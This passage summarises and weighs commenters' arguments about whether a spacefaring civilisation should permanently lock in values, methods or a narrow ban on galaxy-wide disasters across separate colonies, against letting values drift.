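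The theory partly answers this objection. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the two sides want different things and coordinate by both cooperating. But each side has to know the payoffs, the options and the other's reasoning well enough to recognise the game it is in, and a colony whose situation has changed completely might not. The commenter seems right about control when Earth imposes methods on people who haven't been born, but two civilisations that each choose to cooperate because they reason alike are not controlling each other.

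Another commenter thought it would be terrible, and futile, to constrain distant descendants. Our ancestors, for example, might have believed that a society could survive only by sacrificing people to a rain god, and made the practice permanent. The commenter suggested instead giving descendants the means to retrace our reasoning, so they could see why we adopted a rule before deciding whether to drop it.

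A third commenter replied that the ancestors in this example were wrong about a fact. If they had locked in the goal of survival instead of the method, their descendants could have learned that sacrifice was useless and stopped. People can still learn and adapt under a fixed goal, so it might also cause less stagnation than DragonGod feared. But if the ancestors had valued sacrifice for its own sake, better information wouldn't have helped.

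The same commenter argued that leaving values free to change is no safer. Without limits, values may become as horrible to us as human sacrifice, and the people who hold them may then lock them in. The commenter preferred to lock in something, perhaps only rules about how values may change, such as allowing persuasion by argument but not brainwashing, but conceded that the line between the two can be subtle.

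This reply shows that refusing to lock anything in also carries a risk, but it doesn't show that the risks are equal. The commenter guessed that 99 percent of the values a drifting civilisation passed through would be horrible by our standards. That might be true if values changed at random, but people also change their minds because of arguments and experience, and sometimes correct earlier mistakes. Colonies that drift separately are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, whereas a mistake in a shared, permanent constitution would affect all of them.

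A civilisation could reduce that danger by making very few rules permanent, such as a ban on triggering a galaxy-wide disaster. Colonies could still change almost everything else, and people with very different values could have reasons to keep the ban. But even with a ban this narrow, somebody in each colony would have to decide which new technologies it covers, with no way to ask the other colonies.
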